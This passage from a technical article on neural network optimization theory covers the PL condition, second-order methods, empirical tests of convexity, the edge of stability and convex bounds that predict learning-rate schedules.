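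For neural networks, Hermant cites measured cosines between 0.001 and 0.1. With the simplified threshold κ^(−1/4), a cosine of 0.1 is enough once κ reaches 10,000, while 0.001 would require κ to be at least a trillion. Practitioners therefore can't use the theory to predict whether momentum will speed up a particular run. But momentum is easy to try, since it requires storing only one extra vector of p numbers, so the missing guarantee is mainly a problem for proofs.

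### Newton-type methods

Newton's method uses the gradient and the Hessian to fit a quadratic to the loss at the current point, then moves to the quadratic's stationary point. Near a minimum with a positive definite Hessian, it typically converges quadratically, meaning the new error is proportional to the square of the old one. An error of 0.01 becomes roughly 0.0001, then 0.00000001.

Past the interpolation threshold, the Hessian has eigenvalues near zero along the solution set. Newton's method divides by these eigenvalues, but this can be harmless. In the product model with target 1, a Newton step multiplies both weights by 2s/(3s − 1), where s is the current output. Starting from an output of 1.1, the first step gives 1.006 and the second gives 1.00003.

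But Rebjock and Boumal give an example where a Newton step starts close to the minimizers and ends far from them. The function ½(x² + 1)y² is minimized along the line y = 0 and satisfies the PL condition near each point on it. From a point with y = 0.01 and x just below 1/√3, where the Hessian is almost singular, a single Newton step can land about 67 units from the line.

Cubic regularization prevents such jumps by penalizing each step in proportion to the cube of its length. Nesterov and Polyak showed in 2006 that the method converges faster than linearly under the PL condition. Others later proved quadratic convergence, but assumed that the minimization problem inside each step is solved exactly. Rebjock and Boumal prove that approximate solutions also give quadratic convergence if the Hessian changes at a bounded rate. They also show that the iterates stay near the solution set once they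 get close enough.

Trust-region methods limit the step differently, by minimizing the quadratic model within a ball of radius Δ. The loss of local convexity harms these methods because even a slightly negative Hessian eigenvalue puts the model's exact minimizer on the boundary of the ball. The proposed step then has length Δ however close the current point is to a solution. Such eigenvalues exist arbitrarily close to any curved solution set.

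Rebjock and Boumal consider the function (x² + y² − 1)², whose minimizers form the unit circle, and start just inside the circle at (0, 1 − t). As t shrinks to zero, the proposed step approaches (±Δ, 0), which leaves the circle along a tangent. The method would reject a long step like this on this function because it raises the loss. But it would accept the step if the function had a low enough value where the step ends, so no general theorem can guarantee that the iterates stay nearby.

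Solving the inner problem less accurately avoids the difficulty. If each step follows the negative gradient to the model's lowest point in that direction within the ball, the method converges linearly. Practical implementations usually run a few iterations of the conjugate gradient method instead. *Fast convergence of trust-regions for non-isolated minima via analysis of CG* (2023) proves that this version stays near the solution and converges faster than linearly under the PL condition, because the Hessian's small eigenvalues barely affect the early iterations. For other Newton-type methods, *New Globalized Newton-Type Methods for Nonconvex Optimization Problems* (2026) uses a generalized PL condition to prove convergence without assuming that the limit is isolated.

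These results matter to anyone designing a second-order optimizer, but less to someone training a large network with gradient methods. The full Hessian of a network with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries.

### Where the iterates go

Under the PL condition, a gradient step can lead away from the minimizer, as on the "toilet flush" function. At (0.98, −0.20), the direction of steepest descent is within 9° of pointing directly away from the minimizer.

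The detour is limited, though. At distance r from the minimum, the function always lies between ½r² and 1.5r², and at this point it equals about 0.90. As long as the loss keeps falling, r² cannot exceed 1.8, so the distance can grow by at most 34%. For any PL function, quadratic growth gives a similar limit,

dist(wₜ)² ≤ (2/μ)(L(wₜ) − L*),

where dist(wₜ) is the distance to the nearest solution. The right side shrinks linearly, so the distance must eventually follow.

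This behaviour cannot occur with a single parameter, because the PL condition then implies the restricted secant inequality (Karimi et al.). It also cannot occur close to a solution where the loss has continuous second derivatives. In practice, a growing distance from the final weights during training is not by itself a sign of trouble.

Polyak proved in 1963 that the iterates converge linearly to one particular solution. In a linear model, gradient descent always reaches the solution nearest to its starting point, but in a nonlinear model even the step size can change which solution it reaches. Starting from (1.5, 1) in the product model, gradient flow ends near (1.34, 0.74), gradient descent with step size 0.5 near (1.32, 0.76), and Newton's method near (1.22, 0.82).

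All three solutions have zero training loss, so the choice between them hardly matters for optimization alone, but they may give different outputs on new inputs, which can matter a great deal to the person training the network. The PL condition gives no reason to prefer one over another.

### Checking the condition

Convex functions are easy to build from parts because sums of convex functions are convex, and a strongly convex function stays strongly convex when a convex function is added to it. Karimi and colleagues note that the PL condition is not preserved under addition in this way, and that they know of no simple way to recognize a PL function.

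The sum of two PL functions need not be PL. For example, shifting the PL function x² + 3 sin²(x) left by π/2 and right by π/2 gives two PL functions whose sum is, up to a constant, 2x² + 3 cos(2x). This sum has a local maximum at zero, where its gradient vanishes but its value is about 2.4 above the minimum, so it is not PL.

Summing losses can weaken the PL* condition even when one setting of the parameters fits every example. Take two training examples whose gradient rows in J have length 1 and inner product 0.999. Each example's square loss satisfies PL* with μ = 1. For the two together, the tangent kernel has ones on the diagonal and 0.999 off it, so its smallest eigenvalue is 0.001, and μ is a thousand times smaller than for either example alone. The gradients of the two losses almost cancel when the residuals have equal size and opposite signs.

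A training loss is a sum over examples, so checking each example separately proves little. Checking them jointly requires the whole kernel, which has 250 billion entries for 50,000 images in ten classes. A convergence proof requires a bound on the kernel throughout a region.

Someone who only wants to train the network can skip the proof and track ½‖∇L‖²/L during the run. If the ratio stays steady, a small enough gradient step would still reduce the loss by a steady fraction, but this doesn't guarantee the same for later steps.

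## What measurements of neural network training show

The convergence theorems each assume an inequality about the loss and an upper limit on the step size. Researchers have found that the inequalities hold in some real training runs and fail in others, and that typical step sizes exceed the limit.

### Do gradients point towards the final weights?

The restricted secant inequality requires a small gradient step to bring the weights closer to a solution. Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues tested this in *No Wrong Turns* (2023) by training each network twice in exactly the same way. They used the final weights of the first run, w_T, in place of the unknown solution. During the second run, they computed the cosine of the angle between each batch gradient g and the vector w − w_T. A positive cosine means the downhill direction points at least slightly towards w_T.

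- For ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the cosine was positive at every step and mostly between 0.0075 and 0.02.
- For the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, it was negative at a few steps and above 0.0018 for most of training.
- For a transformer on the WikiText-2 language dataset, it was always positive and stayed above 0.05 after the second epoch (an epoch is one pass through the data).

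These gradients are nearly perpendicular to the direction toward w_T, which limits the guaranteed speed of convergence. With the best step size, one step multiplies the squared distance to w_T by 1 − γ², where γ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. At γ = 0.01, reducing the distance a thousandfold takes about 138,000 steps.

The choice of w_T also biases the cosine upwards. With plain stochastic gradient descent and a fixed step size η, the vector wₜ − w_T is η times the sum of all gradients from step t onwards. That sum includes the current gradient gₜ, so

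⟨gₜ, wₜ − w_T⟩ = η(‖gₜ‖² + Σ_{s>t} ⟨gₜ, g_s⟩).

The first term is always positive, so even a random walk, whose steps are unrelated to any loss, has a cosine of about 1/√(T − t). On ImageNet, with more than 5,000 batches per epoch, a random walk with 50 epochs left would have a cosine of about 0.002, similar to the measured values. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 128 images and 100 epochs left, it would be about 0.005, somewhat below the measured range. On WikiText-2, only the last 400 steps of a random walk would reach 0.05, so the alignment there is probably real.

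Guille-Escuret and colleagues discuss this bias and point out that a random walk's cosine rises steadily, whereas the networks' cosines stayed nearly constant for most of training. They also ran the same test on two artificial losses, one convex but very noisy and the other noiseless but strongly non-convex, and got negative values on both. The procedure therefore doesn't guarantee a positive result, but a small positive cosine is weak evidence for the restricted secant inequality.

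An earlier paper, *Gradient Descent Is Optimal Under Lower Restricted Secant Inequality* (2022), reports the same measurement on ResNet-18 with four optimizers. Its main theorem shows that no method using only gradients has a better worst-case guarantee than plain gradient descent on functions that satisfy this inequality and whose gradient is at most proportional to the distance from the solution. Momentum often helps in practice, so Guille-Escuret and colleagues suspect that real losses have further useful properties.

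### Convexity between steps and over the whole run

Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, tested convexity at two scales. On the small scale, they checked whether the tangent plane at the current weights lies below the loss at the previous weights, as convexity requires. For the whole run, they computed the ratio

Σₜ ⟨∇L(wₜ), wₜ − w_T⟩ / Σₜ (L(wₜ) − L(w_T)),

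where w_T is the endpoint of an earlier run. For a convex loss this ratio is at least 1. A ratio between 0 and 1 still supports the standard convex proof with a weaker bound. For example, a ratio of 0.1 makes the bound ten times worse.

| Training task | Between consecutive steps | Ratio over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Consistent with convexity | Above 1 with AdamW, above 0.5 with momentum |
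| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | Not convex | Too low for the convex proof |
| BERT (language model) on web text | Alternates | Between 0.1 and 1 |
| GPT-2 (language model) on mixed text | Consistent with convexity | Negative |

AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales the step for each parameter according to the size of its recent gradients.

GPT-2's loss looked convex from one step to the next but not over the whole run. The loss was higher during training than at the end, so a negative ratio means that the downhill direction pointed, on balance, away from the final weights. This can happen in a curved valley and is compatible with the PL condition, which does not restrict the gradient's direction.

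The ImageNet result seems to conflict with the positive cosines that Guille-Escuret and colleagues measured. Part of the reason may be that Tran and colleagues estimated the gradient from a large batch, which removes most of the bias that arises when the same noisy gradient also helps determine the endpoint. Their endpoint also came from an earlier run, which may not have followed the same path, and the two groups used ResNets of different depths.

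### Eigenvalues during training

Measurements of the Hessian suggest that negative curvature becomes less important as training proceeds. *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (Bu, Xu and Mao, 2026) summarizes four earlier studies in which the Hessian had many large negative eigenvalues at the start of training. These soon moved towards zero and became much smaller in magnitude than the positive ones. For the square loss, this is expected as the residuals shrink. Bu and colleagues call the resulting landscape "approximately convex", but even small negative eigenvalues rule out local convexity.

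The largest positive eigenvalues also vary between parts of a network. Shulgin (2026), in *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*, estimated smoothness, the rate at which the gradient changes, while training a small GPT-style model. The estimates differed substantially between layers, and a formula in which smoothness grows with the gradient fitted each layer's estimates better than a constant did. Most convergence theorems assume a single β for the whole network, which hides much of this variation.

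There is less evidence about the tangent kernel's smallest eigenvalue, because calculating it takes a lot of computing power. Aich and colleagues tracked it only in their digit experiments, where it was too small to explain the speed of training.

For the convolutional network, the evidence came from other measurements, including the PL ratio ½‖∇L‖²/(L − L_T), where L_T is the final loss. The median ratio was about 100, and L − L_T shrank almost exponentially over roughly four orders of magnitude. But L_T was about 0.008, not zero, and the PL* inequality uses L itself instead of L − L_T. When the loss is 1% above L_T, a measured ratio of 100 therefore corresponds to only about 1 in the PL* inequality. The training schedule also reduced the step size towards zero, so the loss would have levelled off even if lower values were still reachable.

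### The edge of stability

A one-parameter quadratic, L = ½aw², shows how large a step can be. Its gradient is aw, so each step of gradient descent gives

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηa)wₜ.

The iterates converge to zero only if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, which means a < 2/η. With η = 0.1, the limit is a = 20. At a = 19, each step overshoots the minimum but lands 10% closer to it, while at a = 21 each step lands 10% further away, so the distance grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps.

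For a quadratic with many parameters, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, determines whether gradient descent is stable. The theorems usually require η ≤ 1/β, which keeps the sharpness at or below 1/η, half the stability limit of 2/η.

In 2021, Cohen and co-authors reported that full-batch gradient descent on neural networks typically does not keep the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian) below 2/η, where η is the step size. When they trained networks on CIFAR-10, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then hovered there, a regime they called the edge of stability. In this regime, the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer periods.

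A smaller step size doesn't necessarily restore the theorem's condition, because it also raises the limit on sharpness, which can then grow further. Tran and colleagues saw signs of this in larger models. They divided the change in a batch's gradient between consecutive steps by the length of the step. This measure takes little compute, and it closely tracked the true sharpness in two small networks. In most of their larger runs with a constant step size, the measure fell, rose and then levelled off. When a schedule reduced the step size, the measure increased. The curvature in these runs therefore depended on η, whereas the theorem assumes that β is fixed and that η is chosen to suit it.

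They also found that the gradient after a step usually had a positive inner product with that step. The loss was therefore rising along the step by the time it ended, even though training was making progress overall. On the quadratic, this happens whenever a is between 1/η and 2/η, because the step passes the minimum but ends closer to it than it started. Noise has a similar effect. The random part of the gradient, ξ, moves the weights by −ηξ and adds about η²ξᵀ∇²L ξ to the inner product, which is positive where the curvature is positive. For GPT-2, the inner product was negative at first but became positive when they shuffled the data or switched to another dataset.

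The stability limit may also explain why Aich and colleagues' widest digit network moved so far from its starting point until they halved the step size. The kernel's largest eigenvalue may have grown with the width, as its smallest did, and pushed the sharpness past 2/η. They did not track the sharpness, so this is only a plausible explanation.

### Why training survives large steps

On a quadratic, gradient descent diverges once the sharpness exceeds 2/η. When training a neural network, it can instead move to a region where the loss is less sharp. In the product model, with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the sharpness at an exact solution is w₁² + w₂², so with η = 0.5, solutions are stable when this sum is below 4. The solution (2, ½) has sharpness 4.25 and is unstable.

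When gradient descent starts nearby, at (2, 0.51), the output alternates between values above and below 1, with growing errors. The loss rises from 0.0002 to about 0.02 over 25 steps. But each step multiplies the difference w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²r², where r is the residual. The oscillation therefore brings the two weights closer in size, which lowers the sharpness. After the sharpness drops below 4, the oscillation dies out, and the iterates converge to about (1.86, 0.54), where the sharpness is about 3.8.

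The PL* inequality holds along this whole path with μ above 3.6, but the step size is too large for the theorem, which requires η below about 0.23 here. A linear model with the same initial sharpness would diverge at this step size because its curvature is the same everywhere. The nonlinearity that removes local convexity also allows the iterates to reach a flatter solution.

In many neural networks, gradient descent tends to increase the sharpness, while oscillations reduce it. The two effects roughly balance when the sharpness is near 2/η. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) describes the outcome with a "central flow", a smooth curve that follows the optimizer's time-averaged path.

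The simplest case has one oscillating direction. Suppose the weights swing around a centre w along the sharpest eigenvector, with mean displacement zero and variance σ². Expanding the gradient to second order in the displacement and averaging gives

average gradient ≈ ∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w),

where S is the sharpness. The second term pushes the centre towards flatter regions, as the oscillation did in the product model. If S stays at 2/η, then σ² must be just large enough for this push to cancel the increase that ∇L alone would cause:

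σ² = −2⟨∇S, ∇L⟩/‖∇S‖².

Substituting this back removes the component of ∇L that would change the sharpness. The centre then moves downhill along the surface where S = 2/η, and the loss there never rises. The loss at the iterates is higher by about σ²/η on average, because they oscillate around the centre.

In the paper's experiments, central flows accurately predicted long training trajectories. They require so much computation that they are practical only for small networks and datasets. Their accuracy falls at very large step sizes and is generally lower for cross-entropy than for the square loss, and they may fail for networks with ReLU units.

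### What this means for the convergence proofs

If the sharpness along a step never exceeds β, the standard bound on the new loss is

L(wₜ₊₁) ≤ L(wₜ) − η(1 − ηβ/2)‖∇L(wₜ)‖².

At β = 2/η the guaranteed decrease is zero. A PL* inequality doesn't restore it, because it only bounds ‖∇L‖² from below, and the factor multiplying ‖∇L‖² is zero. The convex proof fails at the same point because it subtracts a term for overshooting from the progress towards the minimizer, and at η = 2/β the bound on that term equals the progress. Any proof based on a guaranteed decrease at every step therefore fails at the edge of stability, whether or not the loss is convex.

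Central flows suggest a way to repair the argument for PL*. Along the averaged path, the loss decreases at a rate set by the part of the gradient perpendicular to ∇S. If this part satisfied an inequality like PL*, the loss along that path would shrink exponentially. A complete proof would also have to bound the oscillations and the approximation error. The existing evidence for central flows is experimental.

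### Sharpness in language-model training

In some runs, the sharpness falls early in training instead of rising. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models with Meta's Llama 2 architecture and 93 million or 170 million parameters on web text. The largest Hessian eigenvalue jumped after the first update and then fell sharply.

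They connect this to warmup, the common practice of gradually raising the learning rate (the usual deep learning term for step size) from near zero. When they shortened warmup to 16 steps, the loss spiked or stalled near the end of warmup, and higher learning rates produced larger spikes. Over much of the range they tested, doubling the peak learning rate required about twice as much warmup for the best result, but this pattern did not hold at the highest rate.

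When an optimizer rescales the gradient by a fixed positive definite matrix M, the stability limit applies to the largest eigenvalue of M^(1/2)∇²L M^(1/2), not to that of the Hessian ∇²L. AdamW rescales the gradient this way, but its matrix changes during training. Zhou, Sun and colleagues plot eigenvalues of the unscaled Hessian, which support the explanation of warmup but do not show exactly how close training came to the limit.

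### Convex theory and learning-rate schedules

Convex theory still predicts some features of large-scale training surprisingly well. The relevant version assumes that the typical gradient length is at most G. It does not assume smoothness, so it has no limit at 2/η.

The proof starts from the squared distance to a minimizer w*, as in the strongly convex case. Convexity bounds the progress term by the gap L − L*, and G bounds the cost of overshooting. Adding up N steps of size η gives

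average loss − L* ≤ ‖w₀ − w*‖²/(2Nη) + ηG²/2.

Larger steps reduce the first term, which is the remaining effect of the starting point, but increase the second, which comes from bouncing around the minimum. The bound is smallest when η = ‖w₀ − w*‖/(G√N), which makes it proportional to 1/√N.

*The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) compares training curves of Llama-style language models with a more detailed bound by Defazio and co-authors, which applies to the last iterate and to any learning-rate schedule. The comparison covers two common schedules. The cosine schedule lowers the learning rate along half a cosine wave, while warmup-stable-decay keeps the rate constant after warmup and reduces it to zero in a final cooldown.

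The measured loss drops suddenly when the learning-rate cooldown begins, and so does the bound. The bound also correctly predicts that the best peak learning rate is about twice as high for the cosine schedule as for warmup-stable-decay. A standard bound on the best iterate so far does not reproduce the shape of the loss curves.

Bu and colleagues derive simplified versions of the last-iterate bound. After 50,000 steps, the bound on the gap, in units of ‖w₀ − w*‖G/√N, is about 3.3 for a constant learning rate, 2.2 for warmup-stable-decay with a 20% cooldown, 2.1 for cosine and 2.0 for a linear decrease. The constant rate has the largest bound because of an extra factor of √(ln N), which the cooldown removes.

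Schaipp and colleagues then used the theory to choose learning rates for models with 124 million and 210 million parameters:

- They extended a 50,000-step run to 100,000 or 200,000 steps. The bound recommended reducing the learning rate to 52.5% or 37.5% of its earlier value for the additional steps. This lowered the final validation loss by about 0.01 compared with leaving the rate unchanged. Without the adjustment, achieving the same gain would have taken 6% to 7% more training.
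- They switched the smaller model from a 20% cooldown to a linear decrease over nearly the whole run. The bound predicted that the best learning rate would double, which matched the experiments. The loss was 2.954, compared with 2.966 for the best run with a 20% cooldown.

These improvements are small, but the theory found them without a new search over learning rates.

### Larger tests in 2026

Bu and colleagues tested the same theory at a larger scale. The theoretical bound depends on L*, G and the distance to a minimizer, which are unknown for a neural network, so they replaced all three with constants fitted to training data. The fitted constants no longer represent the original quantities.

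For ResNet-18 on ImageNet and a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, they fitted the constants on half of the iterations and predicted the rest. The formula explained at least 95% of the variation in the loss, including its rise and fall under a cyclic schedule. In another 240 runs, they scaled the peak learning rate as 1/√N, where N is the planned number of steps, and the final loss was linear in 1/√N. They extrapolated these lines to runs about 80 times longer and transferred a learning rate tuned on a model with 0.1 billion parameters to one with 7 billion.

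*ScheduleFree+* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a method that does not need a decaying learning rate. A 500-million-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens followed the 1/√t curve closely after an initial period. Another follow-up, *Universal scaling law* (2026), uses the 1/√N rule for the peak learning rate when comparing runs of different sizes.

Some of this evidence is weaker than the close fits suggest. Bu and colleagues also analysed losses from the Chinchilla language models, which other researchers had reconstructed after the original paper did not publish them. The fit was almost perfect for the largest model, with 12.56 billion parameters, but it used two adjustable constants and only three runs. The fitted loss limit for infinitely long training was also higher for this model (2.053) than for one with about 3 billion parameters (2.016), although larger models should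 reach lower losses.

The predicted learning rates are also disputed. Under the convex theory, the best peak rate falls as N^(−0.5). Bu and colleagues list earlier empirical studies that found exponents from 0.125 to 0.70 instead of 0.5, and others that used rates independent of N.

### How a bound can work when its assumptions are false

A proof may use much less than its stated assumptions. The bound on the average loss does not need convexity everywhere. It needs only

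L(wₜ) − L(w*) ≤ ⟨∇L(wₜ), wₜ − w*⟩

for one point w* at the steps that training actually takes, and a weaker inequality on average is enough. The last-iterate bound also compares pairs of iterates with each other. The ratios that Tran and colleagues measured suggest that CIFAR-10 and BERT training meet the average requirement up to a constant factor, even though their losses are not convex.

Many predictions about schedules are also insensitive to the constants. For example, if G stays fixed during training, the ratio between the best learning rates for two schedules does not depend on G or on the distance to w*.

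Bu and colleagues found that the convex formula fits GPT-2 training well, but GPT-2's negative ratio means that even the average inequality failed for the endpoint that Tran and colleagues used. The runs used different data and settings, and the inequality might hold for another reference point. Still, the good fit may have a cause other than convexity.

One candidate is the way noise behaves in any valley. Return to the quadratic ½aw² and add independent noise with variance σ² to each gradient. The iterates settle into random motion around the minimum, with an average loss of

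ησ²/(2(2 − ηa)) ≈ ησ²/4

when ηa is small. This excess is proportional to the learning rate and hardly depends on the curvature a. The same calculation applies across a curved valley of solutions if the noise is steady and the curvature changes slowly. Lowering the learning rate makes the weights settle closer to the valley floor, so the loss drops, whether or not the valley is convex.

Schaipp and colleagues also found that the predicted drop in loss during cooldown is clear only if the gradients do not shrink to zero. In language-model pretraining, the gradients stay noisy because the model cannot fit every token, so this condition holds. The researchers reproduced the drop on a two-parameter convex function with sharp creases, so it requires neither a neural network nor non-convexity. A sudden drop during cooldown therefore does not show whether the loss is convex.

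The 1/√N rate is more informative, because with persistent noise, the PL condition and smoothness would guarantee a faster rate of 1/N for a suitable decreasing step size. The measured curves look more like the general convex bound, which suggests that the PL constant is too small to matter over runs of this length, or that the condition fails. Schaipp and colleagues say they cannot explain the agreement with convex theory, and Bu and colleagues list the same gap among their limitations.
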